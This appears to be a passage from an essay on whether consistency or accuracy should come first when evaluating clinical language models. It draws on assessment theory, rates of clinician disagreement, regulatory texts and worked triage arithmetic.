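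Moss was concerned with complex work, such as portfolios of a teacher's lessons, that markers find hard to score consistently. To address this, readers usually score each part separately, without knowing anything else about the teacher. *Theory Under Construction*, a chapter on how colleges assess writing, explains that Moss proposed instead that experts read all the evidence, interpret it and then discuss their views to try to reach a consensus. Universities already make hiring and tenure decisions this way. Moss wanted to add another way of justifying a judgement, not to abolish reliability.

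Schutz and Moss (2004), in *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, later examined such disagreements. Three pairs of experienced teachers read the same portfolio and scored it on a scale of 1 to 4, with 2 as the pass mark. One pair gave it 1, another 3 and the third 4. The pairs mostly cited the same evidence and agreed on what good teaching was, but they formed different overall interpretations of the evidence. For example, one pair stressed that most of a filmed discussion was simple question and answer, while another stressed the moments when the teacher went further. All three pairs gave a second portfolio a score of 1.

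Schutz and Moss conclude that some portfolios are more ambiguous than others and the usual ways of raising agreement can hide this. If different readers score different parts, nobody interprets the portfolio as a whole, so the disagreement disappears from the results even though the portfolio is as ambiguous as before.

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer to Moss's question depends on what reliability means. Mislevy argued that a judgement can be valid without reliability in the sense of particular statistics, such as correlations between markers, but not without reliability in the sense of evidence credible enough for the conclusion. People who accept weak evidence uncritically may still reach the right conclusion, but only by coincidence. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, still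 blamed unnecessary controversy on conflicting definitions of reliability.

Mislevy's distinction between agreement and credible evidence is useful for clinical models. A model that gives a different but equally good differential diagnosis on each run would score badly on agreement, but its lists could still be credible evidence for a doctor. A model that always gives the same answer would score well, but nobody should treat that answer as credible before checking whether it is correct.

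Moss's defence of disagreement applies only partly to models. Her experts could explain their interpretations, question one another and change their minds in response. When two runs of one model differ, the difference usually starts with a randomly chosen word, and the model generates its reasons afterwards. Still, disagreement between runs can be a sign that a question is open. On the disputed hospital decisions that Landon and colleagues tested, models often changed their recommendation between runs, and different models agreed about as often as they would by chance. A hospital that forced each model to give one recommendation would be treating these decisions as settled, much as separate scoring does with an ambiguous portfolio.

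### How much clinicians vary

A model's consistency also needs to be compared fairly with that of clinicians, who disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. Some of the clearest evidence that clinicians disagree with themselves comes from pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored the same 15 samples on two days for PD-L1, a protein doctors test for to help decide whether to give immunotherapy. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies they had reported on six months before.

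| Judgement | Same pathologist, same answer twice |
|---|---|
| PD-L1 above or below 1% | 95.9% |
| PD-L1 above or below 50% | 91.4% |
| Invasive breast cancer | 92% |
| Early cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% |
| Benign tissue with abnormal cells | 53% |

Agreement falls as the judgement becomes more borderline. The breast diagnoses at the two ends of the range lead to very different care. A woman with benign but abnormal tissue might get a different diagnosis if the same pathologist looked again.

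Clinicians also differ from one another. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, a systematic review, found that agreement on abnormal thickening of the womb lining that can precede cancer ranged from 7.1% to 98.1% across six studies. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Their agreement with one another was moderate (an AC2, a chance-corrected coefficient, of 0.44). Individual clinicians' agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on a weighted kappa, which counts larger errors more heavily.

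By that standard, many models are already consistent enough. A pathologist who gives the same answer 92% of the time is less consistent than a model that gives the same answer on all five attempts at 95% of exam questions. Exam questions are easier to answer consistently than borderline biopsies, though, so a fair test would give clinicians and models the same cases twice, with enough time between readings for the clinicians to forget the cases.

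The heart-risk study also shows why average agreement with the right answer isn't enough. Five of the 11 models matched or beat the clinicians' combined kappa of 0.52. But several models placed patients two classes away from the correct one, calling the highest risk the lowest or the reverse, and none of the eight clinicians did this. A hospital that required a model only to match clinicians' average performance would have accepted those errors.

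Variation between clinicians has one advantage over variation between runs of the same model. Doctors have trained in different places and seen different patients, so a second doctor can catch a mistake that the first would repeat, whereas a second run draws on the same knowledge as the first.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Regulators ask for consistency and accuracy together, and none of the main texts puts either first. The FDA's 2025 guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

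Unlike the FDA draft, the EU's AI Act is law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk systems include those for triaging emergency patients and AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness to stay consistent over the life of the system, for instance after updates, which is different from requiring agreement between runs. A model that is right about 90% of patients every year would seem to meet that wording even if it is right about a different 90% on each run. A regulator could argue that such a model isn't robust, but the wording about consistency doesn't settle whether it is.

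TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist published in 2025, tells researchers what to report when they study language models in health care. It lists consistency, relevance, accuracy and errors among the qualities of generated text to measure, but it doesn't set a pass mark or say which to test first. Güngör Us and colleagues followed it in their dental study and measured stability only by whether accuracy stayed steady. Miao and colleagues used a similar checklist for chatbot studies and asked each question once. Such checklists make it easier for readers to see whether a study repeated its runs, but researchers can comply with them without repeating any.

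### Drafting notes

Whether reliability should come before accuracy depends on the consequences of a wrong answer and who can catch it. Ye and colleagues argue that evaluation should show that a system is good enough for a defined purpose, and that the evidence required should grow with what the system may do. They rank drafting and summarising below decision support, and list consistency of reasoning as a main challenge only for decision support.

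A clinician who was at the consultation reads a drafted note before signing it, and it doesn't matter whether a second run would have used the same words. Evaluators should therefore check accuracy first by comparing notes with transcripts to find invented and missing facts.

Consistency matters more for omissions than for false statements, because readers notice a false statement more easily than a missing one. If a tool always leaves out previous blood clots, the clinic can add a line to its template or ask the developer to fix the tool, but if it leaves them out of one note in five, the doctor has to check every note. For the same average number of omissions, the consistent tool is easier to work with, in line with the argument from predictability. Repeated runs are worthwhile for a short list of facts that could change a patient's care, such as allergies, anticoagulants and recent operations.

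### Suggesting a differential diagnosis

A model's differential diagnoses for the same patient should consistently include any condition that could kill the patient quickly. Requiring identical lists would be a mistake, because several lists are defensible and the doctor can still order tests. If a model lists embolism in nine of ten runs on the breathless patient, leaving it out of the tenth is a serious failure, even if the rest of that list is sensible. Whether pneumonia comes second or third matters much less.

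A hospital could therefore set a strict rule for a few dangerous diagnoses and let the rest of the list vary. Clinicians would first have to decide which diagnoses a good list must contain for each test case, so the hospital would check correctness and consistency together. Where runs still disagree about the leading diagnosis, showing the doctor how many runs put each diagnosis first comes closer to Moss's model, in which disagreement prompts experts to look again.

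### Triage without a clinician

When a patient asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital, there may be no clinician to catch a mistake. Patients may also lack the expertise to judge the advice (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*). Miao and colleagues found that all five chatbots they tested gave unsafe answers, mostly on recurrent infection, sexual health, medicines and self-care.

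Consistency does not reduce the number of patients harmed if the error rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 patients with an embolism consult a chatbot that wrongly tells 2% of them to stay at home. About 20 patients get the wrong advice whether the errors are random or consistent. If the errors are consistent, those patients are perhaps the ones who did not mention their leg swelling.

A developer can find steady errors by running the model once on each of many realistic cases, and can then correct the model. Random errors take repeated runs to find, but the software can guard against them by running the model five times and giving the most urgent answer. If each run has a 2% chance of wrongly telling a patient to stay at home, and the runs are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. This rule doesn't help a patient whom the model tells to stay at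 home on every run.

The rule also causes more false alarms. If the model wrongly tells a patient with a harmless cause of breathlessness to go to hospital on 5% of runs, taking the most urgent of five answers raises that to 23%. Developers would have to weigh those extra hospital visits against the missed clots, which requires knowing how often each error occurs.
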